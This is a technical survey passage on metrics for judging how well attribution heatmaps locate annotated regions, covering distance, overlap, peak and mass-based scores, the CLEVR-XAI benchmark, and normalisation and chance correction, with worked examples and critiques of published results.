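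The two directions measure different errors. The distance from region to map is large when the map leaves part of the region uncovered. Like the proximity score, it does not penalize excess highlighting, so a map that highlights the whole image gets a 0. The distance from map to region is large when the map highlights something far from the region, but a map that highlights only one pixel of the region gets a 0. Taking the larger of the two distances accounts for both errors, though the result no longer shows which one occurred.

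The distance also depends on whether the shapes are filled areas, as in the table, or only outlines. For the whole-image map, the outline is the edge of the image, so the distance from region to map would be 45 pixels instead of 0.

Because the Hausdorff distance is a maximum, a single pixel can determine it. The map with the stray pixel covers the region perfectly, but its distance is 63.6, more than three times that of the square that misses by 9 pixels and as bad as that of a map that highlights everything. Attribution maps often contain isolated specks, especially those from gradient methods. The evaluator has to binarise the map first, so a small change in the threshold can add or remove the speck that determines the score (a later section covers this).

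Averaging distances over the outline is much more stable. *OpenMAP-HIE* (2026), a study of brain lesions in newborns, reports both the Hausdorff distance and the mean distance between the two outlines, taken in both directions. In the example, the stray pixel would raise that mean to less than 1 pixel. The study scores anomaly maps, which mark tissue that looks abnormal, so its results do not apply to attribution maps. The paper also acknowledges that its threshold was chosen for the best overlap with the test annotations, which probably makes its distances look better too.

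### The boundary agreement score

Muhammad and Bendechache (2025), in *More than just a heatmap*, turn the Hausdorff distance between outlines into a score where higher is better:

boundary agreement score = 1 − H / (the image's longer side)

They note that the Hausdorff distance is highly sensitive to outliers, and dividing it by a constant doesn't change that. In the example, the map with the stray pixel scores 0.36, while the two squares that miss the region entirely score 0.88 and 0.82, which look like good results. Scores tend to be high because few mismatches come close to the size of the image. The score can also fall below 0, to about −0.41, because opposite corners of a square image are 1.41 sides apart.

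Muhammad and Bendechache used the boundary agreement score on brain scans and breast ultrasound images, but only as part of a composite called XAlign. XAlign adds 0.5 times the share of importance inside the tumour to 0.4 times the boundary agreement score, then subtracts 0.1 times the share of importance outside. They report that the explanations built into their own network had an average XAlign of 0.884 on the brain scans and 0.929 on the ultrasound images, compared with about 0.65 and 0.73 for Grad-CAM.

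If the formula is right, the ultrasound figure must be wrong, because XAlign can be at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, even with everything inside the tumour and a perfect boundary. The brain scan results for different weights have the same problem. Three of the five settings cap the score at 0.8, but the reported values for the paper's network are between 0.862 and 0.874. Elsewhere, the paper describes the boundary term as an average within a tolerance band, which is a different quantity, but the cap would still apply as long as no term exceeds 1. The paper gives no separate values for the boundary agreement score, so it is hard to tell from this study how well the outlines matched.

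### Attribution-weighted distance

Hausdorff distances need a binarised map. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, propose a version that uses the graded values. For a region G with |G| pixels:

attribution-weighted distance = (1 / |G|) × the sum, over every region pixel g and every image pixel i, of Aᵢ × d(g, i)

where d(g, i) is the distance between the two pixels. If the map's values add up to 1, this is the average distance between a random pixel of the region and a random bit of the map's importance. Without that scaling, doubling every value in the map doubles the distance, so a faint map would beat a strong one with the same pattern.

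Karagoz and colleagues describe the measure as a one-way distance from region to explanation that shows how well the map covers the region, but a true one-way distance would use only the nearest part of the map, and this formula counts all of it. The measure therefore registers excess highlighting, giving 38.4 when the whole image is highlighted. A map that covers the region exactly scores 5.2 rather than 0, because a random region pixel and a randomly chosen part of the map are still some distance apart. A map that put all its importance on one pixel at the centre of the region would score 3.9, so the measure favours a central dot over full coverage. Its lowest possible value also grows with the size of the region, which makes it unsafe to compare scores between images with large and small tumours.

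Karagoz and colleagues tested their measures on synthetic shapes, brain tumour scans and chest scans, but they standardised the scores within each measure before comparing them. Their main results are therefore rankings and give no typical distance in pixels.

### Earth mover's distance

Earth mover's distance treats the map as a pile of earth and the region as a hole of the same volume, and asks for the least work needed to move one into the other. Work is the amount moved times the distance. *Learning Priors of Human Motion With Vision Transformers* (2025) writes it as a minimum over all possible plans. In the notation used here, with γᵢⱼ for the amount that a plan moves from pixel i to pixel j:

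EMD = the smallest possible sum of γᵢⱼ × d(i, j)

The map and the region each sum to 1. The amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its importance in the map, and the amounts arriving must fill the region evenly. The distance is symmetric, so excess highlighting and uncovered parts of the region both increase it, in proportion to how much importance is misplaced. The stray pixel holds about 1% of the map's importance, which has to move about 70 pixels, so it adds only about 0.7 to the distance.

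The other two measures that use graded values are bounds on the earth mover's distance. The distance between centres of mass is never larger than the earth mover's distance, because the centre moves by the average of all the individual moves, and opposite moves cancel. For the ring, importance moves inwards from every side, so the centre stays put even though the earth mover's distance is 16.2. On a map that adds up to 1, the attribution-weighted distance is never smaller than the earth mover's distance. It is the average distance importance would move if every bit were spread evenly over the whole region, including any that was already in the right place.

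Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, a benchmark with planted shapes, convert the work into a score where higher is better:

score = 1 − EMD / (the largest distance between any two pixels)

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) also calls its score EMD, but uses the same ratio without subtracting it from 1, so lower is better. The square that misses by 3 pixels would get 0.91 under the first convention and 0.09 under the second. Dividing by the size of the image compresses the scale, as it does for the boundary agreement score, so the whole-image map, which carries no information, still gets 0.75 under the first convention.

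Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *EXACT* that a map must cover the whole region evenly to get a perfect score. They acknowledge that the measure does not fully account for models that use only part of the region. The penalty can be small. If a model used only the left half of the square in the example and the map showed this faithfully, the distance would be 2.5 pixels, compared with 12 for the near miss. But the penalty grows with the size of the region and can become severe when the region has several separate parts.

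### Points, boxes and outlines

Karagoz and colleagues converted the same masks into filled regions, boundaries, boxes and points, and looked for the combinations of map, reference and measure that scored highest. Boxes paired best with overlap, and points with a test of the map's peak. Distance measures were not among the prominent pairings. A high-scoring combination isn't necessarily a good test, so the choice has to depend on what each kind of annotation records.

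If the region is a single point, the attribution-weighted distance is a good choice, provided the map is normalized to sum to 1. It then equals the earth mover's distance, because all the attribution has to move to that point, and its minimum is 0. The Hausdorff distance would be the distance from the point to the farthest highlighted pixel, which penalizes any map with some width.

With several points, the evaluator has to decide whether all of them should matter. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) replaces each marked point with a small blurred spot, removes anything outside the object, and takes the earth mover's distance from the map to the result. This makes sense if a good model should use all the marked parts. It would also fix the flaw in the solar flare scores, because a map of the whole disk would no longer get 0.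 But the model in the earlier example that correctly relied on one of seven active regions would get an earth mover's distance of 129, the same as its proximity score. Averaging the distance from each bit of importance to its nearest point would give that model a 0, though it would ignore any region that the map leaves out.

A bounding box gives a fairly reliable centre but only a rough extent, and its edges mostly run through background. Distances to its outline would therefore depend on details that the annotator never recorded, as would an earth mover's distance that requires even coverage up to the corners. The distance between centres of mass is more suitable, as long as it is reported with an overlap score to detect ring-shaped and uniform maps, which can have the same centre as the box.

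All of these measures work with either an outline or a mask. Earth mover's distance to the filled mask is probably the best default for attribution maps, since it needs no threshold and small specks barely affect it. Distances between outlines are worth computing only if the position of the border matters and the map is fine enough to show it. A Grad-CAM map with cells of 16 by 16 pixels is too coarse, and a difference of a few pixels between two such maps may come only from how the software enlarged the grid.

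## Overlap, peak and share-of-mass scores

The scores in this section ignore distance, so importance one pixel outside the region counts against a map as much as importance in the far corner of the image. The scores differ in which part of the map they use: the highlighted area, the highest pixel, the values of all the pixels, or only the order of those values. Because of this difference, two scores can rank the same two maps in opposite orders.

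### Two maps of one region

An example image has 100 pixels, 10 of which are in the region of interest. Map A gives the value 1 to 5 of the 10 region pixels and 0 to every other pixel. Map B gives 0.6 to all 10 region pixels, 0.2 to 30 of the 90 pixels outside it, and 0 to the rest. For the first three scores in the table, a pixel counts as highlighted if its value is above 0.5 (a later section covers other thresholds).

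| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the highlight in the region | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of the region highlighted | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Pointing game | Hit | Hit |
| Mass accuracy | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top-5 overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Average precision | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Map A scores clearly higher than map B on mass accuracy but clearly lower on IoU and both curve-based measures. Which map is better depends on the model. If the model's output depends on only the five pixels in map A, then map A is faithful and map B's higher scores are misleading.

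### Intersection over union and its two halves

Let H be the set of highlighted pixels, G the set of region pixels, and |·| the number of pixels in a set. Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, is the area that the two sets share divided by the area that either covers:

IoU = |H ∩ G| / |H ∪ G|

Two simpler ratios separate the errors that it combines:

share of the highlight in the region = |H ∩ G| / |H|

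share of the region highlighted = |H ∩ G| / |G|

Precision (p) is the fraction of the highlighted area that lies in the region, and recall (r), or sensitivity, is the fraction of the region that is highlighted. IoU = 1 / (1/p + 1/r − 1), so IoU can never be higher than the lower of the two. It is also a strict score, since a map with two-thirds of its highlight in the region and two-thirds of the region highlighted scores only 0.5.

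The two halves are worth reporting because very different maps can have similar IoUs. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, trained three networks to recognise drowning in CT scans taken after death. Four radiological technologists outlined the relevant findings in 150 images. The study calls the two halves "saliency cover" and "ground truth cover". When an automatic threshold kept only the most active parts of the maps, the median IoU was 0.19 for one network and 0.17 for another. For the first network, 80% of the highlight was inside the annotated area, but the highlight covered only 20% of that area. For the second, only 19% of the highlight was inside the annotated area, but the highlight covered 63% of it.

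### The pointing game

The pointing game checks only the highest pixel of the map. An image is a hit if that pixel lies in the region and a miss otherwise, and the score is the share of hits:

pointing game = hits / (hits + misses)

The peak score checks whether the map's highest-valued pixel falls inside the region. It needs no threshold and works with a rough annotation such as a box. However, it ignores every other pixel, so a map with one hot pixel in the region still counts as a hit when a patch elsewhere is almost as bright.

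Many evaluators add a tolerance, often 15 pixels, and count a hit if the highest-valued pixel is within that distance of the region. This makes sense for coarse maps such as those from Grad-CAM, but it makes the test much easier when the region is small. The tumour in the first section, an ellipse of 40 by 30 pixels, covers about 940 pixels, and a 15-pixel tolerance expands the target to about 3,300. Scores with and without a tolerance therefore aren't comparable, especially for small regions.

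The evaluator also needs a rule for ties among the highest pixels. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on photographs with outlined objects, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels is in the object. KernelSHAP scored highest under this rule, at 0.961. It divides the image into patches and gives every pixel in a patch the same value, so a whole patch ties for the highest value and only one of its pixels has to be in the object. When the paper instead drew one pixel at random from the top patch, KernelSHAP fell behind a method that had scored 0.855 under the first rule.

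### Mass accuracy

Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total positive attribution that lies in the region. With Aᵢ for the value of pixel i:

mass accuracy = (sum of Aᵢ over the region) / (sum of Aᵢ over the whole image)

The same ratio has several names. Some papers call it "relevance mass accuracy" and others "energy-based pointing game", although it isn't based on the peak. *Playing the Network Backward* calls it "attribution localization" and credits it to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, who computed it with boxes instead of masks. The versions can differ in how they treat negative values, which the next section covers. They also differ on empty maps, where the ratio is 0/0. Some evaluators drop these maps, while *Playing the Network Backward* adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the score 0.

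Mass accuracy is sensitive to faint values because there are usually many of them. In map B, the thirty background pixels have values of only 0.2 each, but their total equals the region's. The effect grows with the size of the image. Suppose a map of 224 by 224 pixels gives the value 1 to a region of 2,000 pixels and 0.05 to every other pixel. The background values would be almost invisible on a heatmap, but the mass accuracy would be only 0.45.

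### Rank accuracy and top-K overlap

Rank accuracy uses the order of the pixels and ignores their values. If the region has K pixels, the evaluator takes the K highest pixels of the map and counts how many are in the region:

rank accuracy = |top K pixels ∩ G| / K, where K = |G|

Map B scores 1.0 because every region pixel is higher than every background pixel, so the haze makes no difference. Map A has only five pixels above zero, so the other five places in its top ten go to pixels tied at zero. The score is 0.5 if the software fills all five places from the background, 1.0 if it fills them all from the region, and about 0.53 on average if it chooses at random. The published formula assumes all values differ, so it has no rule for ties. Maps with many exact zeros are common, and Grad-CAM often produces them.

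Some papers report the IoU between the top K pixels and the region. This adds no information on a single image. Both sets have K pixels, so if the rank accuracy is r, they share rK pixels and together cover 2K − rK, which gives:

IoU of the top K = r / (2 − r)

A rank accuracy of 0.5 is therefore the same result as an IoU of 0.33, although the second looks much worse.

Top-K overlap generalises rank accuracy by letting the evaluator choose K. With K = 1 it is the pointing game, and with K equal to the region's size it is rank accuracy. *Playing the Network Backward* fixes K at 1,000 for every image, about 2% of the pixels. This is lenient for large objects, since a map scores 1.0 if its top 1,000 pixels fall anywhere on a 20,000-pixel object. For a 400-pixel object, even a perfect map can't score more than 0.4.

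### Scores based on curves

The remaining scores treat the attribution map as a classifier that sorts pixels into "region" and "not region". The evaluator lowers a threshold from the highest attribution value to the lowest and records the result at each step. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), a software package for time series, includes two of these scores.

The ROC curve plots the share of the region highlighted against the share of the background highlighted. The area under it is the probability that a random region pixel has a higher value than a random background pixel, with ties counting as half. In map A, half of the region pixels have higher values than every background pixel and the other half tie with all of them, so the area is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

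The precision-recall curve plots the share of the highlight that falls inside the region (precision) against the share of the region that is highlighted (recall). The area under it depends on how the software joins the points. Map A has one point with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.5. At its next point, the whole image is highlighted, with a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1.0. The step rule, known as average precision, gives an area of 0.55, while a straight line between the points gives 0.775.

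The area under the ROC curve and the average precision can differ greatly when the region is small. Suppose a region has 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, and 500 background pixels rank above all of them while the rest of the background ranks below. Only about 1% of the background is out of place, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.99, but the average precision is 0.31, the rank accuracy is 0, and the pointing game is a miss. The area under the ROC curve is therefore close to useless on its own for small lesions or brief events.

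### The CLEVR-XAI benchmark

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced rank accuracy and gave the name "relevance mass accuracy" to a ratio already in use. They wanted the relevant region to depend on the task as well as the image, so their benchmark uses a model that answers questions about images. The 10,000 images are computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface, and the objects vary in colour, material, size and shape.

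Each question comes with a small program that computes the answer from a description of the scene. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the program narrows the set of objects down to one and then looks up its material. The benchmark makes the mask from the objects the program selects, so nobody has to draw it by hand. Each of the 39,761 simple questions concerns one object and has two masks, one for that object and one for all the objects in the scene.

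The 100,000 complex questions have no single right mask. If a question asks how many objects are to the left of the grey cube, the narrowest mask contains only the objects that the program has to identify uniquely, here the cube, so it leaves out the objects that the model has to count. A wider mask adds the last non-empty set of objects that the program found, here the objects to the left. A still wider one adds every set found along the way, which might include all the grey objects. Arras and colleagues left counting questions out of their results for complex questions because the model answered them less accurately, not because of the objects missing from the narrowest mask.

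Arras and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on the model, a Relation Network that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each neuron among the inputs that contributed. Excitation backpropagation is a variant of LRP that counts only positive contributions. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral image to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The table gives mean scores for some of the methods on correctly answered simple questions, measured against the single target object, with standard deviations in brackets.

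| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 (0.17) | 0.72 (0.15) |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 (0.20) | 0.69 (0.18) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 (0.27) | 0.53 (0.18) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 (0.33) | 0.49 (0.19) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 (0.20) | 0.53 (0.14) |
| Gradient | 0.49 (0.35) | 0.34 (0.18) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 (0.10) | 0.17 (0.23) |

Mass accuracy and rank accuracy put the methods in mostly the same order, but the gaps between methods differ. Integrated gradients is well ahead of guided backpropagation on mass accuracy and level with it on rank accuracy. Mass accuracy also varies more from question to question for most methods, especially those based on plain gradients. Arras and colleagues attribute this to outliers, because a few very high values outside the object can make up much of the total but fill only a few places in the ranking.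 Grad-CAM is an exception, as its rank accuracy varies more. Its coarse grid probably contributes to its low scores, since its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 on target objects of more than 1,000 pixels.

These figures show each method at its best, because for each score Arras and colleagues chose the variant of the method, and the way of combining the colour channels, that scored highest on the benchmark itself. The choice made a large difference for integrated gradients, which scored 0.71 with an average colour as its neutral image but 0.27 with the black image its inventors had used.

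The good result for guided backpropagation conflicts with the finding that its maps look much the same after random numbers replace the network's weights. Arras and colleagues suspect that the randomisation tests are at fault. Their figures offer some support for guided backpropagation, which put 72% of its attribution on objects of any kind and 58% on the target. A method that only traced edges would have spread its attribution over all the objects in the scene. So the maps depend on the question, but this doesn't show that they depend on everything the network has learned.

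Judging attribution maps by these scores assumes that the model uses the target object to answer. Arras and colleagues tested this assumption with questions about colour, because an object's colour can be seen only on the object. If the model often answered other questions using evidence elsewhere in the image, such as a shadow that reveals an object's shape, scores should be clearly higher on colour questions. They were almost the same, with a mass accuracy of 0.87 on colour questions and 0.85 on all simple questions for LRP, and 0.70 and 0.71 for integrated gradients.

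This is reasonable evidence that the masks are in the right place, though it is partly circular because it comes from the attribution methods that the masks are meant to check. It also doesn't show how much of the object the model needs, since a few pixels are enough to identify a colour.

The choice of mask also changed the comparison between methods. On complex questions with the narrowest mask, LRP had a mass accuracy of 0.82 and integrated gradients 0.67. With the mask that included every set of objects in the program, the scores were 0.91 and 0.87. With a mask covering all objects, integrated gradients scored slightly higher, at 0.97 to 0.96. Someone who thinks the model compares the target with other objects before answering would use one of the wider masks and see little difference between the two methods.

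### The scores in recent benchmarks

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 usually report two or more of these scores, and the top-ranked method often depends on the score used. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) used IoU and the pointing game in *Saliency-Bench* on eight image datasets, from pets to pancreatic tumours. On X-ray images of luggage, Grad-CAM maps for one network had a mean IoU of only 0.12, but 70% of their peaks were inside the box around the forbidden item. This is plausible for a coarse map and a small item, since the peak can fall inside the box even if the highlighted area is far too large.

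The opposite result, on photographs of everyday objects, is harder to explain. Mean IoU was 0.50, but only 22% of the peaks were on the object. IoU can't exceed the share of the highlighted area that is on the object, so that share averaged at least half. A pixel drawn at random from the highlighted area would therefore have been on the object at least twice as often as the peak was. All six methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on this network show a similar gap. The maps may have peaked just outside the objects, but a mismatch between the IoU and peak calculations seems at least as likely.

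*Playing the Network Backward* reports mass accuracy, the pointing game and top-1,000 overlap on 565 photographs, and a different method scored best on each. KernelSHAP came first in the pointing game, and its top-1,000 overlap of 0.823 was not significantly below the best. Its mass accuracy was 0.565, well below the best score of 0.711. Two forms of LRP had the highest mass accuracy among existing methods, at 0.644, so LRP's strong result in 2020 doesn't seem to have been limited to artificial scenes.

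Power-grid signals provide a real counterpart to maps A and B. In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise disturbances in simulated voltage recordings. The simulation gives the exact time of each disturbance. They compared three attribution methods by the IoU of the top K time steps and by mass accuracy. The figures below are averages over seven types of disturbance.

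| Method | Mass accuracy | IoU of the top K |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.30 |

LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, behaves like map A. Occlusion, which covers one stretch of the signal at a time, behaves like map B. It ranks more of the right time steps near the top, but most of its attribution falls on other time steps. Chen and colleagues left eight other types of disturbance out of these averages because those disturbances last for most of the recording. Nearly every method had an IoU of about 0.997 on them, so these scores don't help compare the methods.

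The same study shows how one set of maps can move from B towards A. It combined occlusion maps from five trained networks, either by averaging them or by taking a low quantile at each time step, which is close to the lowest of the five values. The low quantile keeps only the attribution that all five maps share. It raised mass accuracy from 0.15 to 0.19 and lowered IoU from 0.30 to 0.27. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the maps matching at the core of a disturbance but differing at its start and end. Suppressing the edges concentrates the attribution, but the top K must still contain K time steps, so steps outside the disturbance replace the edge steps.

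Other researchers use location scores as one part of a larger evaluation. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, an evaluation guide for climate science, treated location as one of five properties, alongside faithfulness, robustness, complexity and sensitivity to randomisation. *Playing the Network Backward* selects two versions of each tunable method, one for location and one for faithfulness, because the best settings for the two differ. Baer's package offers mass accuracy, rank accuracy, the pointing game and both curve areas for artificial time series, so an evaluator can compute them all on the same maps with almost no extra work.

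### Whether a map should cover the whole region

IoU can reach 1.0 only if the map highlights the entire region. Arras and colleagues consider this a flaw, because a classifier may rely on only part of an object. Mass accuracy avoids this flaw, as map A shows, but rank accuracy doesn't, although they present both as free of it. A map gets a rank accuracy of 1.0 only if every pixel in the region ranks above every pixel outside, so it still has to cover the whole region. In their results, LRP had a mass accuracy of 0.96 and a rank accuracy of 0.74 when measured against all the objects in the scene. Almost all of the attribution was on objects, yet about a quarter of the top-ranked pixels were in the background, presumably because parts of the objects had values close to zero.

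Full coverage is the right standard if the map is meant to outline an object, because a gap is then an error whatever the model does. It is also right if the model is known to use every pixel, as with the hand-built network that counts coloured pixels. For an ordinary classifier, there is usually no reason to expect full coverage. For example, Zeng and colleagues' annotations for drowning include fluid in the airways, cloudy areas in the lungs and fluid around them. A network could recognise drowning from one of these findings and ignore the others, and a faithful map of it would then have a low IoU in every case with several findings.

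Mass accuracy has the opposite bias. It doesn't penalise a map for missing part of the region, so a map that highlights only a single pixel there scores 1.0 even if the model uses the whole region. Sharpening a map can therefore raise the score without making the map more faithful. *Playing the Network Backward* provides some evidence of this. Its method has a setting for how widely the attribution spreads, and changing it from sharp to diffuse lowered mass accuracy from 0.72 to 0.46. The diffuse maps also showed surroundings that, according to the paper, the network had used. The version tuned for location scores did worse than the untuned one on a faithfulness test that removes the most important pixels first.

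An evaluator who doesn't know how much of the region the model needs can report mass accuracy and the share of the region highlighted separately. If that share is low, the next step is to paint out the part of the region that the map left blank (the five blank region pixels in map A), as with the cross in the X-ray example. If the model's output barely changes, the gap in the map was probably correct.

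## Normalising the map and correcting for chance

Before computing any of these scores, an evaluator has to reduce the attribution method's raw output to one number per pixel. This step can change a score substantially even when the model and the method stay the same. The evaluator also needs to know what score a map would get by chance. If the box around an object fills 60% of a photograph, a random pixel lands in it 60% of the time, so a hit rate of 0.6 is no better than chance.

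### Negative values

Methods such as integrated gradients can give a pixel a negative value, which means the pixel lowered the class score. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 10 of them in the region of interest, and a map gives 1 to each region pixel, −2 to five background pixels and 0 to the other 85.

| Treatment of negative values | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
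| Kept | Undefined | 1.0 | Hit |
| Set to zero | 1.0 | 1.0 | Hit |
| Made absolute | 0.5 | 0.5 | Miss |
| Kept, then min-max scaling | 0.15 | 1.0 | Hit |

In the first row, the values add up to 0, so mass accuracy would require dividing by zero. In the third row, the five negative pixels become the highest in the map. Min-max scaling subtracts the map's lowest value from every pixel and divides by the range. Here it turns −2 into 0 and 0 into 2/3, so the 85 pixels that had no influence end up with most of the map's mass.

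The best way to treat negative values depends on what the sign means. The sign of a plain gradient shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the class score. This has little to do with how important the pixel is, so taking absolute values makes sense. With integrated gradients or LRP, a negative value is evidence against the class. Setting it to zero is right if the region is supposed to contain the evidence for the class, but taking the absolute value is better if the region is supposed to contain everything that affects the output.

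Processing every method's map the same way doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Taking absolute values leaves a Grad-CAM map unchanged, because Grad-CAM has already set its negative totals to zero, but in an integrated gradients map it turns evidence against the class into highlights.

### Colour channels

Many methods give each pixel three values, one each for red, green and blue, and the evaluator must combine them into one. For a pixel with the values 3, −4 and 0, the sum is −1, the largest absolute value is 4 and the sum of squares is 25. If the evaluator drops negative values first, the sum of squares is 9.

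For CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues picked the best of ten pooling rules for each method and score. Taking the largest absolute value was always best for rank accuracy. Summing the squares, sometimes after dropping negative values, was generally best for mass accuracy.

Squaring raises mass accuracy partly because it increases large values relative to small ones. In Map B from the previous section, 10 region pixels have a value of 0.6 and 30 background pixels have a value of 0.2, so mass accuracy is 0.5. Squaring changes these values to 0.36 and 0.04, which raises mass accuracy to 0.75. Rank accuracy stays at 1.0 because the order of the pixels is the same. The squared map contains no new information about the model.

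Most methods ended up with similar pooling rules, so the choice of rule probably didn't distort the comparisons between them much. The exception is Grad-CAM, whose map has only one channel and needs no pooling, so it never benefited from squaring. Its mass accuracy of 0.09 therefore isn't strictly comparable with the 0.85 for LRP, though squaring would be unlikely to close such a large gap.

### Rescaling

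Rank accuracy, the pointing game and the area under the ROC curve depend only on the ranking of pixels by attribution, so any rescaling that preserves the ranking leaves them unchanged. Mass accuracy and the distance between centres of mass also depend on the attribution values.

| Step | Scores based on order | Mass accuracy and centre of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive number | Unchanged | Unchanged |
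| Subtracting the lowest value | Unchanged | Can change |
| Squaring a map without negative values | Unchanged | Can change |
| Setting negative values to zero | Can change through ties | Can change |
| Taking absolute values | Can change | Can change |

Subtracting the lowest value can have a large effect on RISE maps. Their values are average class scores, so even irrelevant pixels usually get a positive value. Suppose the 10 region pixels get 0.6 and the 90 background pixels get 0.4. Mass accuracy is then 6 / (6 + 36), or 0.14. Min-max scaling sets the background to zero, which raises mass accuracy to 1.0. But if a single background pixel had been 0, the scaling would have subtracted nothing, and mass accuracy would have stayed at 0.14.

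Scaling a map by its highest value can also cause problems. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, examined attribution maps for satellite images that show several types of land. LRP divides a class's score among the pixels, so two classes with similar scores have similar attribution totals, even if one covers far more land. In one image, the values for farmland reached only 0.02, while those for the smaller urban area reached 0.18. Klotz and colleagues warn that scaling such maps to run from 0 to 1 makes them more sensitive to outliers. For example, a stray pixel of 0.04 would halve every other value in the scaled farmland map but wouldn't change the scale of the urban map. This shrinkage affects scores that use a fixed threshold but not mass accuracy.

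Baer's package for time series includes a score that avoids both problems with scale. It subtracts the map's mean, divides by its standard deviation and averages the result over the region. A random map scores about 0. The highest possible score is √((1 − g) / g), where g is the region's share of the input. This maximum is 3 when the region fills a tenth of the input and 1 when it fills half, so an average over many inputs gives more weight to those with small regions.

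### The score of an uninformative map

The simplest chance level comes from a map that gives every pixel the same value c. Suppose the region has K of the image's D pixels, so its share of the image is g = K/D. Then:

mass accuracy of a uniform map = (K × c) / (D × c) = K/D = g

A random point hits the region with probability g, because K of the D equally likely positions are in the region. Rank accuracy also has a chance level of g, since K pixels drawn at random include K × g region pixels on average. For IoU, the chance level depends on the share h of the image that the map highlights, and is roughly hg / (h + g − hg). The area under the ROC curve has a chance level of 0.5 for a region of any size, while average precision has a chance level of about g. Baer's package has an option to remove the effect of region size from both curve-based scores, although the ROC area's chance level doesn't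 need this correction.

A standard correction puts chance at 0 and a perfect score at 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

A negative result means the map did worse than chance. The correction changes scores little when the region is small. The target object in CLEVR-XAI covers 428 of 16,384 pixels on average, which gives a chance level of 0.026. After correction, LRP's mass accuracy stays at 0.85 and Grad-CAM's falls only from 0.09 to 0.07. When the region includes all the objects in the scene, the chance level is 0.16. Grad-CAM's score then falls from 0.32 to 0.19, so the larger target accounts for much of its apparent improvement.

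If regions vary in size, correcting each image's score and then averaging gives a different result from correcting the average score. Suppose one region fills 10% of its image and another fills 90%, and the maps have mass accuracies of 0.55 and 0.90. Corrected separately, the scores are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. Correcting the average score of 0.725 by the average chance level of 0.5 gives 0.45. The first approach is better for mass accuracy because it shows that the second map did no better than chance. For the pointing game, it is better to correct the overall hit rate, because a single miss on the larger region would score −9 if corrected separately.

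The correction fails when the region fills the whole image. Klotz and colleagues point out that the top K pixels are then always in the region, so every map gets a perfect score. The score expected by chance is also 1, so the formula gives 0/0. The evaluator should leave such images out because they can't be used to distinguish good maps from bad ones.

### A benchmark of 13 methods on eight models

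*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the chance level matters. The researchers compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, using photographs with outlined objects. The classifiers included an older convolutional network and several vision transformers, which split the image into patches and exchange information between them. The researchers took the absolute values of every map and then applied min-max scaling.

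Their pointing game used the box around each object, which fills 59% of the image on average. Random points should therefore score 0.59, and in their test they scored 0.61. Their mass accuracy used each object's exact mask, which fills 18% of the image on average. They computed mass accuracy for only six of the methods. The table shows those six on Swin-B, a transformer, with corrections based on chance levels of 0.59 and 0.18. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

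| Method | Pointing game, box | Corrected | Mass accuracy, mask | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| VarGrad | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Input × gradient | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The correction matters for plain gradients, whose hit rate of 0.62 is almost entirely due to chance. It doesn't change Grad-CAM's hit rate, because a perfect score stays perfect after correction. Only the harder test, mass accuracy, shows that about half of Grad-CAM's attribution on Swin-B is outside the object. On that test, Grad-CAM's corrected lead over the best of the four gradient methods shrinks from 0.51 to about 0.15. On five of the eight models, VarGrad matches or beats Grad-CAM on mass accuracy.

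Part of the reason is that the average box is more than three times as large as the average mask, so the peak of a broad, smooth highlight can fall well outside the object and still count as a hit. Mass accuracy also takes into account all the attribution that falls outside the object's outline.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid inevitably puts some of the map's mass outside the object. On Swin-B the grid has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, and an average object has about the area of nine cells. Suppose a square object fills exactly 3 by 3 cells and the map highlights them evenly. Enlarging the map with smooth interpolation blurs its border and leaves only 84% of the mass inside the object. Real objects have irregular outlines that don't line up with the grid, which would lower the figure further, but the grid alone probably doesn't explain a score as low as 0.51.

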